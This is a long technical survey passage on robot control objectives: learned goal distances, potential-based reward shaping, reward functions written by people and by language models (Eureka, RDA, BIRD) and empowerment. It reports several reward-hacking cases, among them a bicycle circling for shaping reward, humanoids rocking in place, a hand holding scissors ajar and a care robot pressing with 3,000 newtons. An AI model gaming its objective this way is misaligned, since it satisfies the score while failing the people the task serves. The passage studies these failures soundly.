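Counting the steps to the goal worked better than measuring similarity to it when the robot had to move objects. The arm can match its position in the picture within a few steps, so similarity increases a lot when it does that and too little when the kettle moves. But similarity worked clearly better when the goal was only a body pose, because there it is already a fair measure of progress and the program doesn't have to learn it from scratch. Distance measured in steps is therefore not always better in practice, even if an ideal version would be.

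The method also worked on the pendulum, scoring 788 on a standard swing-up task when given only a goal image. A program that trained on the task's own reward scored 837.

*Time-to-Goal* (Yu and Ye, 2026) applies the idea to a newer kind of world model that turns each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts the next list from the robot's action. Planners for these models usually pick the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal image, measured by the Euclidean distance between their lists. But the models aren't trained to give states closer in time closer lists. Yu and Ye tested how often this distance correctly ranked two states from the same run, one slightly nearer the goal in time than the other. In a simulated set of four rooms, it was right only 50.3% of the time when the states were far from the goal, no better than chance.

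Their remedy leaves the world model alone and trains a small additional network on recordings. Each training example has three states from one run: an anchor, a near state some steps later, and a far state later still. The network maps each state to a new list of numbers, and d is the scaled Euclidean distance between these lists. The program reduces the penalty

max(0, 1 + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far))

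which is zero once the far state is at least 1 further away than the near one. The network learns only an order, so its distances aren't step counts. It needs no rewards and adds 0.18 million parameters, or 1.6% of the world model's size. In the four rooms, it raised the accuracy of the long-range rankings to 61.5%.

Yu and Ye tried two ways of planning with the new distance. One adds it up over the whole predicted path, and the other counts only the last one or two states:

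| Simulated task | Euclidean (%) | New distance, whole path (%) | New distance, end only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 18.0 | 48.3 | 58.7 |
| Moving a cube | 32.0 | 4.0 | 63.3 |
| Four rooms | 40.7 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Pushing a block | 40.0 | 42.0 | 51.3 |

The end-only version raised average success from 32.7% to 63.0%. The best rival design, a three-level hierarchy of world models with over a hundred times as many added parameters, averaged about the same, at 61.7%, but was clearly better in the maze and the four rooms.

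The 4% on the cube task is revealing. Yu and Ye suggest that the whole-path version penalises the arm for the movements it must make before it can grasp the cube. That is the pendulum's backswing again. If the learned distance were the true time remaining, those movements would reduce it, so the network has probably not learned the right distance around the grasp. Scoring only the end state avoids the problem for a plan long enough to include the grasp. (Yu and Ye also shortened the planning horizon on this task, so the new distance may not account for all of the gain over the Euclidean version.)

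The design also makes d the same in both directions, because d is a Euclidean distance between lists, so it couldn't represent the mass that takes 1.41 seconds one way and 4.24 the other. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent alternative based on a *quasimetric*, a distance that may differ with direction. Recordings also show how long a robot took, which may be much longer than necessary. Yu and Ye ran all their tests in simulation.

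### Hints that can't change the task

A less ambitious approach is to keep a simple reward for reaching the goal and add a distance only as a hint. Adding hints to a reward is called *shaping*, and it can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a distant target. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that they rewarded the bicycle for driving towards the target but didn't penalise it for driving away. This hint led to reward hacking, with the bicycle riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point because it collected the reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

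Klassen reduces the problem to four places in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between places has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100, so riding straight there from the first place gives a total of 97. With a bonus of 3 for every move to the right between places, a step right gives 2 and a step left gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total. Without discounting, the bicycle can always get more reward by delaying its arrival.

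Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher nearer the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over three steps, with each later bonus discounted, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

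The intermediate terms cancel. On a long run with γ below 1, the first term on the right approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the robot started, so it shifts every policy's score equally and can't change which policy is best. If runs end early, the same holds as long as every possible final state has a potential of zero.

If γ is 1 and the four places in the row have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well, a step right still earns 2, but a step left now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it did without the hint. The hint adds the same 9 points to every route from the first place to the goal.

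Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing else about the task, potential differences are the only bonuses guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

This makes even a misleading distance fairly harmless. If the pendulum's potential is −θ², the learner loses some points on the backswing, as the rod moves away from upright, and regains them as the rod swings up. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with the potential as its first guess at the values. A poor potential is then a poor first guess, which may slow learning but doesn't change what the learner is trying to achieve. Klassen notes that the best guess would be the optimal value function, because it would leave almost nothing to learn.

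Hartikainen and colleagues' method lacks this protection because it penalizes the distance itself at every step instead of rewarding reductions in it. They give their own proof that the policy ends up taking the shortest path, but the proof depends on further assumptions.

### Someone still has to name the goal

In all of these methods, a person decides where the robot should go. A person chose from recent attempts for the valve, provided a picture for the kitchen, and set a reward at the target for the bicycle. The survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues therefore classifies learned step-count distances as rewards that come from humans, alongside preferences and demonstrations. Hartikainen and colleagues also have a variant in which the program picks the most distant state it has reached as its next goal, but that variant belongs with objectives that have no task.

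Specifying a goal is much easier than writing a cost function, but the goal can include irrelevant details. A picture of a kettle on a burner also shows where the robot's arm was, and the robot may try to match the arm's position too. Mendonca and colleagues see specifying goals as an open problem and suggest using ordinary language.

Some tasks also can't be specified by a goal state, because they have no final state. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that running doesn't fit their method directly, and treat it as reaching a point as far away as possible. An engineer who wants a pendulum upright or hanging still can name one goal state and use the dynamics to define the distance to it, but no single state describes spinning at a steady speed.

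## How are cost functions written in practice, and can a language model write them?

Most designers write a reward as a weighted sum of terms, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, and adjust the weights or terms until the behaviour looks right. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that researchers sometimes call this process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

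The number of terms varies. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, count two to four terms in the rewards for the usual simulated running robots and eight in the reward for Lunar Lander, where a craft has to land between two flags. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, scores walking by multiplying factors for posture (upright and standing), a forward speed close to 1 metre per second, and low motor effort. Because the factors are multiplied instead of added, a good speed can't compensate for a fallen posture. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write a reward for a humanoid that has to walk to a package and push it to a target. That reward has seven terms, one for each step of the task.

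### Tuning by hand

Even four weights can be hard to set. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied practitioners designing rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes Hungry-Thirsty as a test on which practitioners have struggled. The 2023 paper's subtitle names two faults, overfitting and invalid specification. An overfitted reward suits the learning program the designer happened to test it with, while an invalid specification doesn't describe the intended task.

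Muslimani and colleagues then tried Lunar Lander with 11 practitioners, all of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each participant watched 15 pairs of video clips, along with an expert's verdict on which landing in each pair was better, and adjusted the eight weights until satisfied. After every change, five of the participants saw the total reward that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw a single number for how well the reward agreed with the expert. If the reward ranks P pairs as the expert did and Q pairs the other way, with no ties, that number is

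(P − Q) / (P + Q)

so a reward that agrees on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.6.

Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from the group that saw the agreement score, and 20% of the time with rewards from the other group. Given the reported standard error, one of the other group's five rewards must have worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The labour involved is clearer. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, and they didn't have to train an agent between changes, which is usually the slowest part.

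### The crash rate in a reward

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues object to designing rewards by trial and error. The reward defines the problem, so a designer who adjusts it until one learning program does well is changing the problem to suit that program. The reward's weights may also have different effects with another program or a longer training run, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward. They accept trial and error for tuning hints that stay separate from the true reward, and for changing the true reward when watching the robot has changed the designer's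 view of what the task is. The second exception covers many cases, since people often work out what they want by seeing a result they dislike.

Designers rarely kept hints about how to drive separate from the results they wanted. At least 13 of the 19 publications scored how the car drove as well as the results, for example by penalising lane changes. That penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

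Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make on a reward, several of which require no training. One is to compare two drives when people would agree on which is better. In the first, the car drives well for half the trip and then crashes. In the second, it stays parked. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the rewards, and seven of them gave the crash the higher total. This happens whenever the reward for half a trip's progress is larger than the penalty for a crash.

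Another check finds the crash rate at which driving scores no better than staying parked. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip has a total reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If p is the probability of success, the two options score the same when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. A car that crashes on one trip in six therefore scores as well as one that never leaves. If a full trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is five full trips and half of another, or 55 kilometres per crash. To bring the figure to 100,000 kilometres, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to about 100,000. Few people would guess that number by looking at the formula.

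None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. Even under the strictest reward, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.)

Designers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. Early in training the car crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right to me only if the designer knows the true value, which the check is meant to establish.

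### Handing the loop to a language model

Ma and colleagues automated this process in 2023 with a system called Eureka, and many variants have followed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides the common procedure into five stages:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
2. The system checks that the programs run. Some versions also reject rewards that look bad, for instance because they score a failed attempt above a successful one.
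3. It trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. It evaluates the policies.
5. It selects one or more winners and gives the model feedback on them, and the model writes the next batch.

In one run of Eureka, a language model wrote eight reward functions for training a robot arm to press a button. The policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the model data on how each of its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then revised that function.

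The same paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs competing methods under the same conditions. The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth trained only four. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

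The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

- giving the model a history of the last four turns
- summarising the feedback it receives
- ranking rewards by task success
- evaluating each policy from the point in training where it scored highest on its own reward.

The researchers then added a few simple choices to an existing method, and the two resulting methods ranked first and second. Many of the more elaborate ideas in this literature, including several of the researchers' own, made little difference outside the setting they were designed for.

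Revising a reward using feedback helps less than one might expect. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, Eureka did about equally well whether the language model wrote 16 candidate rewards at once or revised one reward 16 times. Revision helped on the other three. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, mostly in grid worlds. The prompts for revision contained advice about common mistakes. When the first prompt contained the same advice, none of six comparisons across three language models showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. Without that advice in the first prompt, revision raised an agent's success at finding a key in a grid-world corridor from 31% to 87%.

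The BIRD researchers suggest that later rounds add little because the model mainly adjusts the coefficients of a weighted sum, much as a person would. On the robot-arm tasks, the model's rewards also stayed about equally far from the ones experts wrote for the same tasks through all five rounds, and how close they were didn't predict how well the policies did.

Still, language models write better rewards than people on several benchmarks. On 12 tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues measured success rates of 74% with the benchmark's hand-written rewards and 87% with Eureka's. On four harder humanoid tasks, the success rate was 8% with the hand-written rewards, 42% with Lee and colleagues' own method, and slightly higher with Eureka.

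### What "unsupervised" means in BIRD

BIRD sorts methods into supervised and unsupervised, where "unsupervised" means only that the method has no access to the benchmark's score during the search. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) is unsupervised in this sense. In place of the score, it uses a model that can interpret images to rate, from video frames, how much of the task the robot completed.

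RDA still starts from a written description of the task, so the robot's objective is supervised in the ordinary sense. The BIRD researchers also looked at task success when they chose the settings for their unsupervised method, although the method itself didn't use those results.

### High scores, strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

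The clips included 67 policies that had learned to walk or crawl in HumanoidBench. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the reference reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs. This might have been a quirk of the learning program, so the researchers also scripted one motion in which the robot hopped while facing backwards and another in which it rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies.

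Hopping backwards is arguably a case of an ill-posed task, because the reward never specified a gait. If the robot only rocks in place, though, the reward is a bad proxy, because the robot has neither walked nor crawled.

In the most worrying case, a simulated care robot had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, which is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

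It is hard to tell from this how common such behaviour is, because the researchers picked clips to cover a range of scores. Of the 75 clips that rated high for completion and also had a naturalness rating or were eligible for one, 11 rated low for naturalness. Both raters worked on the paper, and they agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the naturalness ratings for the humanoids hardly varied, and 70 of 73 were the lowest possible.

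Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, give rates for a more obvious kind of failure. They examined rewards that two automated methods, Eureka and URDP, had generated for 20 tasks with a simulated robot hand:

| Problem with the generated reward | Eureka (%) | URDP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High reward but the task fails | 10.4 | 4.7 |
| No useful signal to learn from | 21.2 | 12.6 |

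In one example of the first problem, the hand had to open a pair of scissors and the model included a reward for the scissors being open. The hand learned to hold them slightly open and collect that reward indefinitely.

These rates come from Yang and colleagues, who propose a rival method and so had a reason to look hard for faults in the existing ones. The rates also cover all the generated rewards, including many bad ones that Eureka would discard because it keeps the reward whose policy succeeds most often. However, this definition misses any robot that passes the success test in a way nobody wanted, like the hopping humanoid.

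### Learning the reward from people

The other main route is to fit a reward to people's choices or demonstrations. For choices between two clips, the program assumes that people are more likely to prefer the one with the higher total reward. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the usual model gives the probability of choosing the first as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If one clip's total reward is 1 higher than the other's, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. The program adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

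Muslimani and colleagues instead trained rewards to maximise a smooth version of the agreement score from their Lunar Lander study. This matched or beat the usual method on three simulated control tasks. It also distinguished driving styles better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

Someone still has to decide which quantities the reward can depend on. Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for this in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds a way to measure each objective, and a program sets the weights from the designer's choices between invented outcomes. With two terms, such as trip time and jerkiness, only the ratio of the weights matters. This ratio can be expressed as an angle, and each choice can halve the range of possible angles. If both weights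 are positive, ten choices can narrow that range from 90 degrees to less than a tenth of a degree.

This is very efficient if the answers are right. But each question is one that earlier answers leave open, so there is never a contradictory reply that might reveal a mistake. The choice of measurements can also bring back the proxy problem. In Shi and Knox's example, collision avoidance is measured by peak acceleration or jerk, which would penalise a car even for braking hard to avoid a collision.

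Many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, as the three-link arm showed. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studied one reason for this with a real robot. Suppose someone guides the robot's arm as it carries a mug of coffee past a laptop. They concentrate on keeping the mug upright, and its distance from the laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about that distance or just weren't paying attention to it.

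Merker and colleagues write the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures one feature of the movement (such as distance from the laptop), θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. Someone who cares a lot (θ = 1) but pays little attention (β = 0.1) behaves exactly like someone who cares little (θ = 0.1) but pays full attention (β = 1).

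As a remedy, they have the robot look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tell the person which feature it is unsure about, and ask for new demonstrations. The robot then learns from these, assuming that the person was attending to the feature it named.

Twelve people tried three versions of the request. The robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation in one, showed its current best movement before asking in another, and named the feature in the third. On a scale where 1 is the full range of reward across the test movements, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021. The other two versions made it slightly worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

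Naming the feature helped only a little, and much of the gain came from the program's assumption about attention. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption to all three versions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. They also made sure the robot always named the right feature, which it wouldn't always do in ordinary use.

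People did need the help. When they only watched the robot's movement, they often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

### What moves to the evaluator

With automated design, the designer no longer has to find terms that guide learning, set their weights or spend weeks watching failed policies. Eureka needs only a function that scores the finished behaviour, and this is often much easier to write than a reward a robot can learn from. For the package task, the score can check whether the package reached its target.

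But that score is still a hand-designed objective, and a program now searches for rewards that do well on it. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the instructions said to stay in contact with the package and push it, but the humanoid trained on Eureka's reward threw or kicked it to its target, and the success score did not distinguish this from pushing.

RDA did better than Eureka because it used video of the robot's behaviour to revise the reward. In one round the robot pushed the box by leaning its chest against it. The model detected this in the video and rewrote the reward so that progress counted only if both hands touched the box. The new version multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1, whereas their average would be 0.5, so pushing with one hand earns very little. Over several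 rounds RDA's rating for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. A second language model gave those ratings, so they are only as reliable as that model's judgement of a video.

The BIRD study gives some reason to doubt such judgements. When policies were poor, its model judge's scores were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters' were. On the best policies, the judge's average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the humans' stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on the judge therefore gets its least accurate guidance when choosing between good policies. The judge had also been scoring some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, which the researchers discovered only because people looked at the clips.

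Replacing the model with a person wouldn't solve all of this. The human raters' judgments of task completion correlated strongly with the benchmark for the robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly for the care robot (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26). Nobody can see from a video how hard an arm is pressing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving the judge the relevant measurements as well as the images, which would probably have revealed the force of 3,000 newtons. But someone has to realise beforehand that force matters, and a designer who realised that could also have put it in the cost function.

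## How can the dynamics alone supply an objective?

Using the dynamics only to measure distance still requires someone to specify a goal. *Empowerment* needs no specified goal because it scores each state by how many different outcomes the robot's actions could produce from there. The calculation requires a model of the dynamics, a horizon and a list of what the robot can sense.

### Counting outcomes on a grid

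Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, illustrate the idea with a robot on a square grid. At each step the robot can move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and nothing is random. A move into a wall leaves it in place. Its one-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach:

| Position | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
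|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 2 | 1.00 |

In the corner, the two blocked moves have the same result as staying, so the five actions give only three outcomes, and a robot that maximised empowerment would leave. The logarithm makes empowerment add across independent choices, so two such robots in open space have 25 joint outcomes and 4.64 bits between them, twice as much as one robot.

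Over n steps in open space, the robot can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 13 for two steps and 61 (5.93 bits) for five. Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. If the box can't move, it blocks some paths, and five-step empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the robot can push the box, the outcome includes where the box ends up, and empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 220 combinations of positions. The formula is the same in both cases and has no term for the box, so the difference comes entirely from the dynamics.

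The result also depends on what the robot senses. If the robot can push the box but can't detect it, its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there.

### When actions are unreliable

Suppose a robot can step left or right, but one time in ten it slips and goes the other way. Counting both outcomes overstates the robot's influence, because it doesn't fully control which one it gets. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for messages sent over noisy lines, provides a way to correct for this.

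The *entropy* of a random quantity S measures how uncertain it is:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

If the robot chooses left and right equally often, its next position has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knows which action it chose is still uncertain because of the slips, and that remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

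Raising 2 to this power gives an effective number of outcomes, here about 1.4.

Mutual information depends on how often the robot chooses each action, so it can be misleading. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a robot with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the same state. If the robot chooses all 100 equally often, the mutual information is only 0.056 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), even though the robot can choose between two states. If it takes the action that leads to the other state half the time, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

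The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve:

C = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S)

The maximisation matters more over longer horizons, because most long action sequences may end in the same place. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, a robot with two actions can fall into a trap it can't leave. From one state, nearly all of its 32 five-step sequences end in the trap. Choosing all 32 with equal probability gives an effective number of 1.14 outcomes, whereas the best distribution gives 2, the same as for a single step.

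### The definition from 2005

Klyubin and colleagues define the empowerment of a state s as the capacity of the channel from the robot's next n actions to its sensor reading afterwards:

E(s) = the maximum over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

They had the same complaint about hand-written objectives that Karl and colleagues later made. They wanted one function that would work for any body in any environment, and they looked to biology to find it. Evolution works mainly through death, and they doubted that this could equip an animal to act well in every situation. They suggested that animals may also have a general way to judge which situations are good to be in.

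In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv collect some candidates for such a guide. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move elsewhere, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, players do better when they seek *mobility*, the number of moves open to them. These examples share a rule that the first paper words as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

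The biological claim remains a hypothesis. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) wrote in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, that no work had yet settled it. Engineers can use empowerment for robot control even if the claim is false, as long as states with high empowerment are usually good states for the robot to be in.

The definition counts only influence that the robot can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the reader also feels which hand moved. Someone therefore has to decide which sensors count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes that decision an explicit part of the mathematics by multiplying the state by a matrix that selects the components the robot is to control.

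Empowerment also depends on what the robot knows about its present state. Suppose a switch reverses the robot's left and right actions half the time. If the robot can see the switch, it can reliably choose either cell and has 1 bit of empowerment. If it can't, each action is equally likely to lead to either cell, and it has no empowerment. Salge and colleagues cite a proof that knowing more about the state never lowers empowerment on average.

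They also stress that the channel has to describe the effects of actions, which recordings may not show. If a robot always brakes near walls, its recordings link braking with walls, although braking doesn't produce walls. To measure the influence of its actions, the robot has to vary them independently of the situation.

### The pendulum as a noisy channel

Counting distinguishable outcomes fails for a pendulum because every torque leads to a slightly different angle, so with a perfect sensor the count would be infinite in every state. The usual solution is to treat the torques as a signal and the final angle as a noisy version of it, and to measure how much information the angle carries about the torques.

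For a simple calculation, put a mass of 1 kilogram at the end of a weightless rod 1 metre long, with gravity of 9.81 m/s² and no friction. For small angles x, measured from upright in one case and from straight down in the other, the equations of motion are

upright: x″ = 9.81x + u

hanging: x″ = −9.81x + u

where x″ is the angular acceleration and u the torque. These *linearised* equations replace the sine of the angle by the angle itself.

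Now give the rod a brief push of unit strength τ seconds before reading the angle. With k = √9.81 = 3.13 per second, the push changes the reading by

upright: sinh(kτ)/k

hanging: sin(kτ)/k

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, grows exponentially, while the ordinary sine oscillates. After half a second, the push has changed the upright rod's angle by 0.73 radians and the hanging rod's by 0.32. Without gravity, the change would be 0.5. Gravity pulls an upright rod further in the direction of the push but pulls a hanging rod back, so instability raises empowerment.

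The reading combines the effects of all the pushes over T seconds, plus sensor noise with variance σ². The motor also needs a limit, or its influence would again be infinite. Suppose the squared torque, added up over the T seconds, may average at most P. The motor influences the angle most if it spends this budget in proportion to the effect of each moment's push, which for an upright rod means pushing hardest at the start. The variance it can produce in the angle is then W × P, where

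upright: W = ∫ sinh²(kτ)/k² dτ

hanging: W = ∫ sin²(kτ)/k² dτ

with τ running from 0 to T. This W is the squared gain from the torque to the angle.

A normally distributed quantity with variance v has an entropy of ½ ln(2πev). The reading has variance WP + σ² if the torques are unknown and σ² if they are known. Subtracting the two entropies gives the capacity:

C = ½ ln(1 + WP/σ²)

With P/σ² = 100, the results are:

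| | Upright | Hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gain over 0.5 s | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| Capacity over 0.5 s (nats) | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| Squared gain over 1 s | 2.09 | 0.051 |
| Capacity over 1 s (nats) | 2.67 | 0.91 |

Over one second, the motor has about 14 effective outcomes when the rod is upright and 2.5 when it is hanging. The extra time adds little for the hanging rod because it swings out and returns to the bottom in almost exactly a second, so a push at the start barely changes the final angle. For the upright rod, each further second adds about 3.1 nats. That rate is the rod's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate. The linear equations hold only while the angle stays small, so over longer times the figures are meaningful only if both the torque budget and the noise are very small.

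*Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) derived the capacity for linear systems in general and showed that it depends on the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix that control engineers already use to describe how strongly a motor can move a system in each direction. W is the Gramian's entry for the angle.

The upright rod's advantage depends on where the noise comes from. If the noise disturbs the motor instead of the sensor, gravity amplifies it as much as it amplifies the torque. W then multiplies both the signal and the noise and cancels out, so the upright and hanging rods have the same capacity. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) use the same pendulum in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, and for this reason they say that sensor noise is essential when comparing states. Computing empowerment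 therefore requires an assumption about the sensor as well as the dynamics.

### Dividing the effort between two readings

If the sensor reads angular velocity as well as angle, the motor has two quantities to influence, and some patterns of torque affect them more than others. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds combinations of the two readings that the motor can influence independently. If combination i has squared gain ρᵢ and receives pᵢ of the budget, and the noise variance is 1, the capacity is

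C = the maximum of ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢpᵢ), with the pᵢ adding up to P

(Tiomkin and colleagues describe ρᵢ as the singular value, but the formula needs its square.)

The solution is called *water-filling*. Imagine a tank whose floor has a different height, 1/ρᵢ, under each combination. Pour in an amount P of water, and the depth over each part of the floor is that combination's share:

pᵢ = max(0, level − 1/ρᵢ)

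Combinations that the motor can hardly influence have a high floor and may stay dry.

For the upright rod over half a second, the squared gains are 1.22 and 0.006, so the floor heights are 0.8 and 169. A budget of 100 is too small to reach the higher floor, so all of it goes to the first combination, giving a capacity of 2.41 nats. For the hanging rod, the squared gains are 0.26 and 0.014, so the floor heights are 3.8 and 69. The budget divides into 83 and 17, and the capacity is 1.67 nats. The upright rod still has the higher capacity, although at this budget the motor uses only one combination when the rod is upright and both when it hangs. These figures assume equal noise in radians and in radians per second, which reflects the choice of units more than the pendulum itself.

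### From a score to a controller

A capacity is only a number attached to a state. The simplest way to control a robot with it is to predict the state that each permitted action leads to and take the action whose next state has the highest empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues do this at every step. If the actions are continuous, the robot can instead follow the gradient:

u ∝ Bᵀ∇E

∇E is the direction in which empowerment rises fastest, and B describes how the action changes the next state. A pendulum's motor acts on the angular velocity, so in effect this rule pushes in whichever direction would change the velocity to raise empowerment. When the pendulum hangs motionless, the two directions are symmetric and the gradient is zero, so it needs a small disturbance to start moving, as it does under Tedrake's energy rule.

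A controller that always moves toward higher empowerment treats empowerment as if it were a value function. But empowerment doesn't satisfy the value function's recursion, and nothing guarantees an uphill path from every state to the best one, so the robot can stop at a local maximum.

Karl and colleagues avoid this by using empowerment as a cost for each step, with the sign reversed. For a policy π that passes through states z₁ to z_T, the cost to minimise is

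C(π) = −(the expected sum of E(z₁), …, E(z_T))

The policy can now pass through states with low empowerment to reach higher empowerment later, just as a controller with an ordinary cost can use a backswing. This version has two horizons, the number of steps over which the program measures empowerment and the number T over which it adds up the results.

Both approaches involve two easily confused ways of choosing actions. The *probing distribution* is the imagined spread of actions that achieves the capacity. The *executed policy* is what the robot does. In the corner of the grid, the best probing distribution gives each of the three reachable cells a probability of one third. A robot that acted on this distribution would wander at random, whereas the executed policy leaves the corner. Similarly, an upright pendulum scores well because strong pushes either way would have very different results,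 but a controller that maintains that score makes only the small pushes that hold the rod in place. Salge and colleagues express this distinction by saying that empowerment measures only *potential* influence.

Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* that this separation obscures how the objective relates to the robot's behaviour. The usual linear method spreads the probing torques around zero, so the score describes what the robot could do if it were otherwise coasting. Chung, Shah and colleagues instead spread the torques around a planned sequence and search for the plan with the highest capacity. The robot carries out the plan's first torque and then plans again, as in MPC.

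This also makes the calculation easier, because a search that only compares plans needs just the first derivatives of the dynamics, to linearise them. Following the gradient of the resulting capacity would also take second derivatives. Chung and colleagues describe their method as a single policy for probing and acting. That description is slightly generous, because the robot executes only the centre of the distribution and the spread around it is still hypothetical.

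### Finding the best distribution

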